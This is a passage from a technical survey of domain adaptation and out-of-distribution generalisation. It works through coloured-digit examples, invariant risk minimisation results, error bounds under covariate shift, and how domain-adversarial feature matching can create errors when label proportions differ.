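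The strongest recent evidence for IRM comes from text. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, added shortcuts to book reviews, news articles and film plots. In one set-up, close to Colored MNIST, they flipped 20% of the labels and inserted words that agreed with the final label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 0% at test time. On film plots, test accuracy was 14.7% with ordinary training and 72.8% with IRMv1. They also tested correlations caused by a hidden common cause and by biased selection of examples. In all nine combinations of dataset and mechanism, IRMv1's test accuracy was higher than that of ordinary training, by 7 to 58 percentage points, but its accuracy on data like the training data was 2 to 12 points lower.

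Further tests match the two-bit analysis. When the training environments do not differ, IRMv1 reduces to ordinary training. Its test accuracy tends to rise as the difference between them grows. More label noise makes ordinary training rely more on the shortcut but has little effect on IRMv1.

Grunenwald and colleagues also used a correlation found in real biographies, between gender and profession. They resampled the data so that gender matched the stereotype for the profession in 99% of one training environment and 80% of the other, and reversed the relation at test time. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43% to 79%. They also inserted actors' names into film reviews as false clues to the sentiment, with less clear results. A moderate penalty raised accuracy from 73.9% to 74.5%, and a penalty ten times larger lowered it to 70.4%, even though the model then depended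 much less on the names.

These experiments used only two environments and text features with 768 dimensions, but they probably do not contradict the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues, because the experimenters varied one shortcut and held the rest of the text distribution fixed. They also trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed language model, so the results do not cover networks flexible enough for the nonlinear failure. Most importantly, they knew the shortcut and built the environments to expose it. Grunenwald and colleagues report that earlier studies with naturally occurring environments, such as genres of text, found little or no consistent benefit.

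IRM is still used as a baseline, for example in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026), and as a component of larger systems. *RMBRec* (2026), a study of recommender systems, compares three versions of the idea and describes REx as the more stable and practical choice.

Lopez-Paz (2026), one of the inventors of IRM, writes in *Against All Likelihood* that the evidence for IRM as a better alternative to ordinary training "was limited". He attributes this to the difficulty of the optimisation problem and to the use of a single label per example, which carries too little information to determine which mechanism a model should learn. He still defends invariance as a principle and sketches a way to use it with language models, which is to ask a model the same question in several contexts, for instance from the perspectives of different medical specialists, and keep only what the answers have in common.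 Written reasoning might then reveal a shortcut that a bare label hides, provided that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Lopez-Paz offers no experiments for this proposal. He also notes that different contexts for one model are not independent sources, so the comparison would not remove an error present throughout its training data.

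## Coloured digits with clean labels: covariate shift holds and the colour rule can still win

Without the random label flips of the previous section, a red or green 7 has label 1 in every environment, so covariate shift holds exactly. Colour is still a spurious feature, because it can agree with the label in 85% of source images and only 10% of target images.

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) calls core features *fully informative* if the rest of the image adds nothing about the label once the core features are known, and *partially informative* otherwise. Shape is fully informative about clean labels. It is only partially informative about the labels in the original Colored MNIST, because the colour there depends on the label after random flipping. If the flips had nothing to do with the colour,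 shape would still be fully informative.

### How clean are human labels?

Ahuja and colleagues claim that most human-labelled datasets are of the fully informative kind, since an annotator reads the digit and ignores its colour. They make an exception for photographs so blurred that annotators rely on the background. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) take a similar view in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They object that common explanations of shortcut learning assume the shortcut improves prediction in the training data, whereas in a standard task such as recognising hair colour in celebrity photographs, the hair alone determines the label.

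This is a claim about how annotators work, and it is supported mostly by common sense. Ahuja and colleagues assume that the annotators of Beery and colleagues' camera-trap photographs did not need the background, and they classify the photographs as fully informative on that basis.

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for estimating how much a small departure from clean labels matters. Suppose a digit looks like a 7, with 1% doubt about its label, and has the colour matched with label 0. The probability of label 1 is 0.92 if colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, and 0.999 if it agrees only 10% of the time. Covariate shift fails slightly, but the best prediction stays the same. If colour agrees 99.9% of the time, however, the probability drops to 0.09, and the best prediction follows the colour. Human labels are therefore clean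 enough for the best prediction to follow the shape as long as doubtful images are rarer than images with the "wrong" colour.

A spurious correlation can hold without violating covariate shift, because the assumption concerns the label given the whole image rather than the label given one feature, such as colour.

### The two-bit calculation without noise

With the same source and target as before, but with clean labels, the four combinations look like this:

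| Shape | Colour | Share of source | Share of target | P(Y=1) in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (red) | 42.5% | 5% | 1 |
| 1 | 0 (green) | 7.5% | 45% | 1 |
| 0 | 1 (red) | 7.5% | 45% | 0 |
| 0 | 0 (green) | 42.5% | 5% | 0 |

The shape rule is never wrong, so λ = 0. Shape and colour match in 85% of source images and 10% of target images, which makes the divergence term 0.75. The 2010 bound then gives:

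| Rule | Source error | Divergence term | λ | Bound | True target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the colour | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Predict the shape | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The bound is exact for the colour rule and very loose for the shape rule. The divergence term comes from the change in how often these two rules disagree, but it is the same for every model in H. So it adds 0.75 to the bound for the shape rule, even though changing the colours cannot affect that rule. The bound does rank the two rules correctly, which it did not do with noisy labels.

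A bound based on ratios fits this case better. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, a set of lecture slides, defines the weight ratio C as the smallest ratio of source probability to target probability over all inputs. Under covariate shift with noiseless labels,

err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) / C

In the example, C = 7.5/45 = 1/6, so the target error is at most six times the source error. This bound is 0.90 for the colour rule and 0 for the shape rule, and both equal the actual target errors. As long as C is positive, meaning that support overlap holds, any model with no source error also has no target error. According to the slides, the bound may be meaningless if no model gets close to zero source error, and estimating such ratios can take an unrealistic number of target examples.

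### True of the images, false of the colour

Suppose a model's representation keeps only the colour. A red image has label 1 with probability 0.85 in the source and 0.10 in the target, so P(Y|colour) changes even though P(Y|image) does not. This happens because P(Y=1|red) is the share of red images that show a high digit. That share depends on the mix of images, and covariate shift does not restrict how the mix changes.

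In the bound of Zhao and colleagues, the divergence is 0.75 and the labelling disagreement is zero when the model receives both bits. When it receives only colour, the divergence is zero and the disagreement is 0.75. The bound for the colour rule is 0.90 in both cases, but only the divergence is observable. Covariate shift holding for the images therefore does not justify matching features, because the assumption needs to hold for the features.

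With clean labels, matching would still lead to the right feature, shape, in this example. Colour alone and shape alone both have zero divergence, but shape has a source error of 0 and colour has 0.15. This gap shrinks as the source correlation grows.

When the correlation between colour and label is 100% in the source, the source contains only red high digits and green low digits, so the shape and colour rules both have zero source error. The divergence between source and target is still zero for either feature alone. λ is 0 for shape and 0.9 for colour, but calculating λ requires target labels. Support overlap fails because 90% of target images have a combination of colour and digit that never occurs in the source, so C = 0. IRM cannot help if the correlation is perfect in every training environment, because colour then appears as stable as shape.

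The covariate shift assumption also doesn't determine whether shape or colour is the right rule. Labelling all source and target images by shape satisfies the assumption and fits every source label, and so does labelling them all by colour. Unlabelled target images are equally compatible with both rules. We know that shape is the right choice only because we know what the people who made the dataset wanted.

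### Why models use the colour when shape is enough

Many models rely on spurious features even when the correlation with the label is well short of perfect. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, set out to explain this for tasks that should be easy. In these tasks, the core feature predicts the label perfectly, its distribution is the same in all environments, a linear model can use it, and the spurious feature takes only two values in training.

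Their analysis concerns linear classifiers, with the labels and both bits coded as −1 or +1. The *margin* on an image is the model's output times the label, so it is positive when the prediction is correct. If a linear model can separate the two classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss eventually approaches the *max-margin classifier*, which has the smallest weights that give every training image a margin of at least 1.

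On the two-bit data, this classifier gives colour no weight. The margin is w_shape + w_colour on images whose colour agrees with the label, and w_shape − w_colour on the rest. The smallest weights that make both at least 1 are w_shape = 1 and w_colour = 0, however strongly colour correlates with the label. So the simplest version of the cow and camel problem does not reproduce the failure it is supposed to illustrate.

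Real digits differ in how clearly they show their class. Nagarajan and colleagues found that a max-margin classifier needs larger weights to fit more images, and they suspect this is because larger samples contain rarer, harder images. Images whose colour disagrees with the label form a small group, so the hardest of them tends to be easier than the hardest image whose colour agrees with the label.

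Suppose the least clear image has a shape score of 0.1 in the large group and 1 in the small group. Without colour, the shape weight must be 10 to give the large group's image a margin of 1. Weights of 1.82 on shape and 0.82 on colour give both images a margin of 1 and are much smaller overall, so they are the max-margin solution. But if the large group's unclear digit appears in the other colour, its margin is 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64, and the prediction is wrong.

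Nagarajan and colleagues call this a *geometric skew*. Let r be the size of the weights that it takes to fit the small group by shape alone, divided by the size of the weights that it takes to fit all images that way. If the spurious feature takes the values −1 and +1, they prove that

1 − 2√r ≤ w_colour ≤ 1/r − 1

When r = 0.01, the colour weight is at least 0.8, so changing a digit's colour can undo most of a margin of 1 or reverse it. As r approaches 1, the upper limit on this weight goes to zero and the classifier stops using colour.

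They also describe a *statistical skew*, which comes from stopping training after a finite time and affects even the two-bit data. At the start all images have about the same loss, so when colour agrees with the label 85% of the time, the first update changes the colour weight by 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 for every 1 that it adds to the shape weight. Later updates shrink as the loss falls. The equations can be solved directly for the exponential loss, which behaves much like the logistic loss. The colour weight settles at ½ ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 0.87, while the shape weight keeps growing, but only like the logarithm of the training time. The ratio of the colour weight to the shape weight therefore goes to zero, but halving it requires squaring the training time.

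To separate this effect from the geometric one, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images, one in which the spurious feature agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed. They then repeated the images in the agreeing copy until it was ten times as large as the other. Repeating images doesn't change the geometry, yet neural networks trained on this unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature than networks trained on the balanced one.

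Puli and colleagues trained a logistic regression model in a linear simulation with 1,000 training examples and 300 input dimensions. One input was the label itself. Another was a shortcut, ten times larger in scale, that agreed with the label 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test. The remaining 298 were noise. The model reached 100% accuracy in training but less than 40% in the test, even after 50,000 passes through the data. It used the shortcut for the training examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and memorised the noise in the rest.

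This does not contradict the bounds, because zero training error does not imply zero source error. On fresh examples the model was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of the time when it did not. That implies an error of about 16% on fresh source data, which a held-out sample would have revealed. This error shrinks as the source correlation gets stronger, which makes the problem harder to detect from source data.

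Their remedy is to reward equal margins instead of large ones, with a loss that rises again once a margin exceeds some threshold. On the two-bit data, the margins are w_shape + w_colour and w_shape − w_colour, which are equal only if w_colour is zero. Puli and colleagues prove the same for their simulated data when there are more examples than dimensions, and report less reliance on shortcuts in several image and text tasks. The argument holds only if the labels are clean, because a model based on shape has a negative margin on any image with a flipped label and so cannot give every image the same margin.

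### Four versions of the coloured digits

Ahuja and colleagues (2020) test ordinary training and IRM on clean labels and on three kinds of noisy labels. In all four versions, the training environments have parameters of 0.1 and 0.2, and the test environment has a parameter of 0.9.

- **Clean labels (selection):** They drew digits and colours independently, then kept each image with a probability that depended on whether its colour matched its label. Colour agrees with the label in 90%, 80% and 10% of the images that remain.
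- **Colour follows the label:** This is the original Colored MNIST.
- **Colour follows the flip:** They again flipped 25% of labels, but the colour depends on whether a flip took place. Colour alone then says almost nothing about the label, but it does help in combination with the shape.
- **Mixture:** The colour follows the label with probability 0.8 and the flip otherwise.

| Version | Ordinary training, 1,000 images | IRM, 1,000 images | Ordinary training, 60,000 images | IRM, 60,000 images |
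|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 47.3% | 42.8% | 8.2% | 9.6% |
| Colour follows the label | 78.0% | 77.1% | 72.0% | 32.8% |
| Colour follows the flip | 65.2% | 65.6% | 67.6% | 44.9% |
| Mixture | 65.4% | 67.0% | 59.7% | 32.8% |

The figures are test errors, and a perfect shape rule would have an error of 0% with clean labels and 25% with noisy ones. With clean labels, more data largely solves the problem for ordinary training, as the error falls from 47% to 24%, 16%, 10% and 8%. The colour disagrees with the label in only about 150 images in a sample of 1,000, but in about 9,000 in a sample of 60,000. IRM has no consistent advantage with clean labels. With noisy labels, more data does little for ordinary training but helps IRM a great deal.

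The theory in the paper predicts this pattern. Take a finite class H that contains the true relation between input and label, and let L be an upper limit on the loss. Under covariate shift, ordinary training comes within ν of the lowest possible squared loss on the training environments, with probability 1 − δ, once it has more than

(8L²/ν²) · ln(2|H|/δ)

examples. For IRM the 2 inside the logarithm becomes a 4, and a second requirement applies that does not depend on the size of H. With a large class the difference is negligible. When the spurious feature is an effect of the label or shares a hidden cause with it, ordinary training stays biased even with unlimited data. IRM approaches the right model at a comparable rate, given enough environments and a linear or polynomial relation.

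However, ν measures loss on the training environments. To rule out a model based on colour, ν must be smaller than the difference in loss between that model and the shape model. This difference is 0.1275 when colour agrees with the label 85% of the time and about 0.001 when it agrees 99.9% of the time, so the formula requires some 16,000 times as many examples in the second case. This is pessimistic, since with clean labels a single image whose colour doesn't match its label refutes the pure colour rule. But the experiments confirm that a few such images are not enough for a neural network to reject that rule.

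IRM's success on the noisy versions also depended on the penalty weight. The 2020 study chose the weight using held-out images from the training environments, but considered only four values, all of 10,000 or more. Ahuja and colleagues (2021) tried 25 values, starting from 0.1, on the original Colored MNIST. When they chose the value by accuracy in the training environments, IRM's test accuracy was 16% to 18%, no better than with ordinary training. It reached 67% only when they chose by accuracy in the test environment. This is probably because using colour improves accuracy in the training environments, which favours a small penalty. The 2020 study could not select a small penalty because it considered only large ones.

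### New values of a feature

So far the target has contained the same kinds of images as the training data, in different proportions. The 2021 paper also covers features that take values never seen in training. In its model, the label depends on which side of a hyperplane the core features lie, and is then flipped at random at a rate q that is the same everywhere. The input is an invertible linear mixture of core and spurious features.

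Its impossibility theorem shows that if the core features are bounded in training and there is a gap between the two classes, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error q in every environment. More than one hyperplane fits through the gap, and all of them fit the training data equally well, but examples from an unseen environment can fall where two of these hyperplanes disagree. Extra training environments do not help if they leave the gap open. In linear regression, by contrast, IRM's guarantee needs enough environments but no support overlap, because knowing a linear function over one range determines it everywhere.

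If the core features stay within the range seen in training, the result depends on the spurious ones. For example, a model might add the shape bit and half the colour bit, both coded as −1 or +1. The sign of its output always matches the shape, so it makes no errors on any of the four combinations. Ordinary training and IRM both permit this model. But if the colours in the target are three times as saturated, so that the colour feature is −3 or +3, the output for a green 7 is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the prediction is wrong.

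Ahuja and colleagues therefore add an *information bottleneck*: among the models with low enough error, choose the one whose output has the least entropy, that is, the least variation. On the two-bit source, shape and colour together have an entropy of 1.61 bits, and either feature alone has 1 bit. Only shape combines 1 bit with zero error. They prove that the bottleneck removes spurious features in their linear model under these conditions:

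- The core features are bounded, leave a gap between the classes and take no new values in the target.
- In every training environment, the spurious features are a linear function of the core features plus continuous, bounded noise with mean zero.

The noise is essential because, with a perfect source correlation, shape, colour and the two together all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the bottleneck cannot distinguish between them.

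With noisy labels the bottleneck can even make things worse. If the label depends on two core bits in combination and a single spurious bit predicts it better, compression favours the spurious bit. For this reason they also combine the bottleneck with IRM. In the experiments they used the variance of the features in place of entropy, with the following test accuracies:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Ordinary training with bottleneck | IRM | IRM with bottleneck |
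|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with clean labels, ten classes | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Original Colored MNIST | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Camera-trap photographs | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| Objects on coloured backgrounds | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

Adding the bottleneck to ordinary training raises accuracy on all four, but 71.8% on clean digits is still far below the 99.0% of a model trained on digits without the colour correlation. The 50.2% on the original task is about what guessing would achieve.

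The theorem does not fully explain the first row either. Each digit in that dataset has its own colour. It always appears in that colour in one training environment, but gets a random colour 10% of the time in the other, so every combination of digit and colour occurs in training. But the second environment has 20,000 images, so there are only about 20 for each of the 90 unusual combinations. Ordinary training's failure here is more likely due to too few examples, together with the skews that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, than to missing overlap.

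### Covariate shift with an error near 1

In the perfectly coloured source, the large divergence was at least some warning. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) constructs a case with no such warning. Twelve equally spaced points on a line are numbered 0 to 11. The target consists of the six even points, all labelled 1, and the source consists of the six odd points, all labelled 0. H contains the threshold rules, which predict 1 to the left of some position and 0 from there on.

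Covariate shift holds because no point has two different labels. One threshold rule fits the source perfectly, and another fits the target perfectly. Two threshold rules disagree on an interval, and any interval contains nearly equal numbers of even and odd points, so the divergence term is only 1/6. But the rule that always predicts 0 has no source error and is wrong on every target point. The rule in H with the lowest combined source and target error predicts 1 for point 0 and 0 for everything else, which gives λ = 5/6. The 2010 bound for the always-0 rule is therefore 0 + 1/6 + 5/6 = 1, which equals its target error. With a thousand points of each kind, the divergence term would be 0.001 and λ would be 0.999.

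The true labelling alternates from point to point, which no threshold rule can express. The bound of Zhao and colleagues therefore fails here too, because the class of rules is not rich enough. The bound's labelling disagreement term is zero, so it would limit the error to at most 1/6.

One might hope that a cleverer algorithm could use the unlabelled target data to avoid such failures. Two theorems in the paper exclude this. Theorem 1 says that covariate shift and a small λ are not sufficient if the divergence may be large. Theorem 2 says that covariate shift and a small divergence are not sufficient if λ may be large. In both cases, for every algorithm and every sample size, there is a labelling for which the target error is at least ½ with probability at least ½. The proofs share the same steps:

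1. Choose a source and a target that have no inputs in common.
2. Choose two labellings that agree on the source and are opposite on the target. Covariate shift holds under both.
3. The algorithm receives the same data in both cases. Whatever model it outputs, each target prediction is right under one labelling and wrong under the other, so the two target errors add up to 1.
4. For every sample, at least one of the errors is therefore ½ or more, and so at least one of the labellings leads to such an error at least half of the time.

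The perfectly coloured digits illustrate Theorem 1 if the target contains only the two combinations of shape and colour missing from the source. Labelling by shape and labelling by colour then give the same labels on the source and opposite labels on the target. λ is zero under either labelling, and the divergence is 1. The points on the line illustrate Theorem 2 because the even points could all have label 0 or all have label 1, and the divergence is small either way.

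A small divergence and a small λ are sufficient together, whether or not covariate shift holds. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that the covariate shift assumption is "in a sense irrelevant in this setting". It cannot replace either condition.

The verdict applies to settings without useful support overlap. The paper notes that giving every missing point a tiny probability would not change the examples much, so strict overlap is not enough. But if the weight ratio C is reasonably large, the bound err_S(h)/C applies, and it relies on the covariate shift assumption. In the clean two-bit example with 85% agreement, a perfect source model is also perfect on the target because of this assumption.

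### How much data does overlap require?

Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that even a good weight ratio may not be enough in practice. Suppose that covariate shift holds, that C is at least ½, and that the learner knows a very simple class (VC dimension 1) containing a perfect rule for the target. For any finite set of possible inputs, there is such a class for which no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε with probability 1 − δ unless source and target samples together number at least

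√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · number of possible inputs)

For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, with ε and δ both 0.1, that is roughly 10¹¹⁸ images. The result concerns the hardest class, not digits in particular. Much of the difficulty goes away if the learner knows a simple class that contains a perfect rule for the source, because ordinary training can then find a model with almost no source error, and the ratio bound limits its target error. Ben-David's slides also give a guarantee for labelling each target input like its nearest source example, if labels rarely change within densely populated regions. But with ten input dimensions, halving the part of that guarantee that depends on sample size takes 2,048 times as many examples.

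These are worst-case results, and the worst case may be rare. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, keep covariate shift but average over the situations a learner might face, weighted by their prior probability. The best learner then gives each target input its most probable label given the data. Dong, Liu and Mao measure difficulty by the remaining uncertainty about the target labels, averaged over target inputs, and prove that this uncertainty sets a lower limit on any learner's error.

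The coloured digits show how remaining uncertainty differs from a divergence. Before we see any data, the label is equally likely to follow shape or colour. If colour agrees with the label in 85% of the source, every combination of shape and colour appears there with its label, so no uncertainty remains. If colour agrees in 100% of the source, the two labels are equally likely for 90% of target images. The remaining uncertainty is then 0.9 bits per image, and the best possible learner has an expected error of 45%. The divergence term differs little between the two cases, at 0.75 and 0.9. If we are 95% sure beforehand that people label digits by shape, the expected error in the second case falls to 4.5%. That improvement comes entirely from what we know about the annotators, because no amount of source data or unlabelled target data would change the odds.

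## Two intervals mapped onto each other: what matched representations can hide

With clean coloured digits, covariate shift held for the images but failed for a representation that kept only the colour. Many domain adaptation methods train a network to make source and target features look alike. This training can produce features for which covariate shift fails, even if it holds for the raw inputs and the data contain no spurious feature.

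### Domain-adversarial training step by step

The best-known of these methods is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) derives it directly from the bounds of Ben-David and colleagues. In a DANN, a *feature extractor* computes the representation, a *label predictor* predicts the label from it, and a *domain classifier* (or discriminator) predicts from the same representation whether the input came from the source or the target.

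Write L_y for the label loss on source examples and L_d for the domain classifier's loss on all inputs. One training step then looks like this:

1. Take a batch of inputs, half of them labelled source examples and half unlabelled target inputs.
2. Adjust the label predictor to reduce L_y.
3. Adjust the domain classifier to reduce L_d.
4. Adjust the feature extractor to reduce L_y − αL_d, so that the features help the label predictor and hinder the domain classifier.

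The minus sign in step 4 trains the feature extractor to increase the domain classifier's loss. Ganin and colleagues implement this with a *gradient reversal layer* between the two. The layer passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back, so standard training software can carry out all the updates in one pass. In their image experiments, they raise the weight α gradually from 0 to 1 because the domain classifier's signal is noisy at the start.

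L_y stands in for the source error, and the domain classifier estimates the divergence term. The closer the classifier's accuracy is to chance, the smaller that estimate is. The objective has no term for λ. Ganin and colleagues state that the target error can be low only if some classifier does well on both distributions, but in the same paragraph they conclude that a low source error will carry over to the target once the features are indistinguishable. That conclusion assumes that matching the features leaves λ small.

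The method can work well. In one small experiment, the source was two interleaved crescents of points, one for each label, and the target was the same figure rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network misclassified some of the target points, while DANN classified every point in both sets correctly. In another experiment, the source was computer-generated numbers and the target was photographs of house numbers. DANN closed almost 80% of the accuracy gap between training on the source alone and training with target labels.

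Other methods replace the domain classifier with a formula. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is the largest difference between a function's source average and its target average, over a class of smooth functions of the features. CORAL (correlation alignment) compares the covariances of the features. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the source features must move to match the target features. All of these are zero when the two feature distributions are identical, and none of them uses target labels, so the next example applies to all of them.

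### The same bound before and after the map

Zhao and colleagues constructed an example in which each input is a single number. The source is uniform on (−1, 0), and inputs above −½ have label 1. The target is uniform on (1, 2), and inputs below 3/2 have label 1. A single rule, which assigns label 1 to inputs between −½ and 3/2, makes no errors on either distribution. Covariate shift therefore holds, but only because the two distributions share no inputs.

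Now let the representation be

g(x) = x + 1 for x ≤ 0, and g(x) = x − 1 for x > 0.

This map sends both intervals to (0, 1), where both distributions are uniform. But label 1 occupies the upper half of the interval in the source and the lower half in the target. For example, the source input −0.25 has label 1 and the target input 1.75 has label 0, and both map to 0.75. Any prediction at 0.75 is therefore right for one and wrong for the other. The same is true at every other point, so source error and target error add up to 1 for every classifier.

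Let H be the set of rules that predict 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it. Two such rules can agree on the whole source and disagree on the whole target, so the divergence term is 1 before the map is applied.

| Classifier | Source error | Divergence term | λ | Bound | True target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect rule on the raw input | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Best source classifier after the map | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

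The 2010 bound is 1 in both rows, but the map lowers the divergence from 1 to 0 and raises λ from 0 to 1. A learner can estimate the divergence but not λ, so the part of the bound it can observe falls to 0 while the target error rises from 0 to 1.

The labelling disagreement term also goes from 0 to 1 if we use the one labelling function that fits both intervals. Zhao and colleagues put its starting value at ½ because they extend the source and target labellings separately, each beyond its own interval. The data do not determine those extensions, so the term has no unique value when source and target do not overlap.

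The failure on the original Colored MNIST has a different cause, a conditional shift that is present in the images themselves. In the interval example, the raw input has the same relation to the label everywhere, but the learner creates an unstable feature, the position within the interval. Someone who searched the source data for spurious correlations would find none.

### A second map that matches equally well

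Another map also matches the intervals, but without the harm. It keeps x + 1 for the source but uses 2 − x for the target, which flips the target interval as well as moving it. Both distributions are again uniform on (0, 1), but label 1 is now in the upper half for both, so the classifier that is perfect on the source is also perfect on the target.

Source error and divergence are zero for both maps, so the training objective doesn't distinguish between them. A network might still be more likely to learn the flipped map, which is arguably the simpler curve. It can rise over the source, stay level across the gap and fall over the target, while a continuous version of the harmful map has to rise, fall and rise again. But if the target's labels were reversed, the flipped map would be the harmful one, so a bias toward simple maps helps only when the simpler map matches the target's labels.

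Dong, Liu and Mao measure difficulty by the learner's remaining uncertainty. If the learner has no prior belief about how the labels on one interval relate to those on the other, that uncertainty is complete, and no choice of representation can reduce it. In testable learning, a test on the raw inputs could reject this target sample for lack of overlap. A test on the mapped features would not detect the problem, so the raw inputs have to be compared before the representations are matched.

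### Different label proportions rule out a perfect match

A different map would have avoided the failure in the interval example. But when the proportions of the labels differ between source and target, every map that matches the features perfectly leads to errors.

*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu et al., 2019) illustrates this with pictures of cats and dogs. Half of the source pictures show dogs, but only a quarter of the target pictures do. If the features have the same distribution in both, any classifier that uses them predicts "dog" equally often in both. A classifier that makes no errors on the source labels half of the source pictures "dog", and therefore half of the target pictures too, so it must be wrong on at least 25% of the target.

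The same counting works for any classifier on the matched representation. Let ρ_S and ρ_T be the shares of label 1 in source and target, and let p be the share of inputs for which the classifier predicts 1, which is the same in both domains because the representations match. The source error is at least |p − ρ_S| and the target error is at least |p − ρ_T|, so their sum is at least |ρ_S − ρ_T|.

Theorem 4.3 of Zhao and colleagues also covers features that match imperfectly:

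err_S(h) + err_T(h) ≥ ½ (d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T))²

Here d_JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The first distance compares the label proportions in source and target, and the second compares the features. The theorem applies if the first is at least as large as the second. Its proof has four steps:

1. The classifier computes its predictions from the features, so the predictions cannot differ more between source and target than the features do.
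2. On each distribution, the distance between the true and the predicted label proportions is at most the square root of the error.
3. By the triangle inequality, d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) ≤ d_JS(Z_S, Z_T) + √err_S + √err_T.
4. The square of a sum of two numbers is at most twice the sum of their squares, which gives the factor ½.

For the cats and dogs, the squared distance between the label proportions is about 0.049. If the features match perfectly, the theorem therefore guarantees only that the joint error is at least 0.024, about a tenth of the lower bound from simple counting. The theorem's advantage is that it uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which adversarial training approximately minimises.

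This problem can still occur under covariate shift, because a change in the mix of inputs often changes the label proportions too. For example, one collection of photographs may contain more camels than another.

The theorem also gives only a trivial bound for the two intervals. Each label makes up half of the source and half of the target, so the lower bound on the joint error is 0, although the actual joint error is 1. Equal label proportions are necessary for a perfect match without errors, but they do not prevent a map from mixing up the classes.

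### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Zhao and colleagues tested the prediction on three collections of digits: MNIST, USPS (from scanned mail) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). The ten digits occur in different proportions in each collection. They converted all images to grayscale at 16 by 16 pixels, trained the same small network with DANN on four pairs of source and target, and tracked its accuracy on the target's test images.

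In all four cases, target accuracy rose quickly in the first ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. Someone without target labels would see only source accuracy improving and have no reason to stop early.

The theorem would lead us to expect this decline, but the decline does not establish the cause. A map that increasingly mixes up classes, as in the interval example, could produce the same curve even if the label proportions were the same. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), a later study by Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, provides stronger evidence. They made the source proportions of MNIST and USPS more uneven and again saw DANN's accuracy fall after a few passes through the data. When they corrected the matching for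 the label proportions, accuracy kept rising.

### Lost information and missing support

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath reached similar conclusions at about the same time in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*. They assume covariate shift for the raw inputs and ask how a representation changes the terms of the 2010 bound. Their first proposition is that replacing the raw input with a fixed representation never raises the divergence or lowers λ. This is because the classifiers that use the representation are a subset of those the network could have learned, and removing classifiers cannot increase the largest disagreement between a pair or reduce the lowest joint error.

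The label probabilities for a feature value can change when the mix of inputs that map to it changes, as with the colour of the clean digits. In general, covariate shift in the inputs remains covariate shift in the features only if the representation is invertible, meaning that the input can be recovered from it. But an invertible representation cannot make the source cover more of the target. Increasing the overlap therefore requires discarding information, with the risk that the label probabilities for a feature value will differ between source and target.

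Johansson and colleagues propose a bound in which this risk has its own term. For classification error, it has three parts:

- **Weighted source error.** Where source features are common enough, the bound weights each source error by how common its features are in the target relative to the source.
- **Missing support.** Where source features are rare, the bound adds the amount by which the target's probability exceeds the source's.
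- **Information loss, η.** This is the average difference, over the target features, between the classifier's error under the target's labels and its error under the source's labels for the same features.

Unlike the first two parts, η is not observable. For the mapped intervals, the first two parts are zero and η is 1. The new bound is as loose as the old one here, but it shows that the looseness comes from the map rather than the data, because η is zero for any invertible representation.

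The second part also corrects a fault of methods that compare whole distributions. Johansson and colleagues give two examples. In the first, the source completely covers the target, and adaptation is possible without further assumptions. In the second, much of the target lies outside the source. The MMD is larger in the first example, but their measure of missing support is 0 there and 0.33 in the second.

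One experiment used all of MNIST as the source and an MNIST target from which digit classes were removed one after another. The source covered everything in the target, so training on the source alone should have been enough, but DANN did steadily worse as more classes were removed. With MNIST-M as the target, which consists of digits blended with colour photographs, DANN helped when few classes were missing, but as more were removed it eventually did no better than source-only training.

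They then froze DANN's features and fitted a new classifier to them using target labels. This classifier did almost as well as a network trained entirely on the target. The features therefore still separated the target's classes, but DANN had matched those classes with the wrong source classes. Similarly, in the interval example, the rule "label 1 in the lower half" classifies the mapped target perfectly, even though the classifier learned on the source fails completely.

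### Relaxed matching

To handle different label proportions, Wu and colleagues relax the exact match and require only that no kind of feature is more than 1 + β times as common in the target as in the source. Target features must therefore lie where source features exist, but their proportions may differ. For the cats and dogs, β = 0.5 is enough, because cats are 1.5 times as common in the target.

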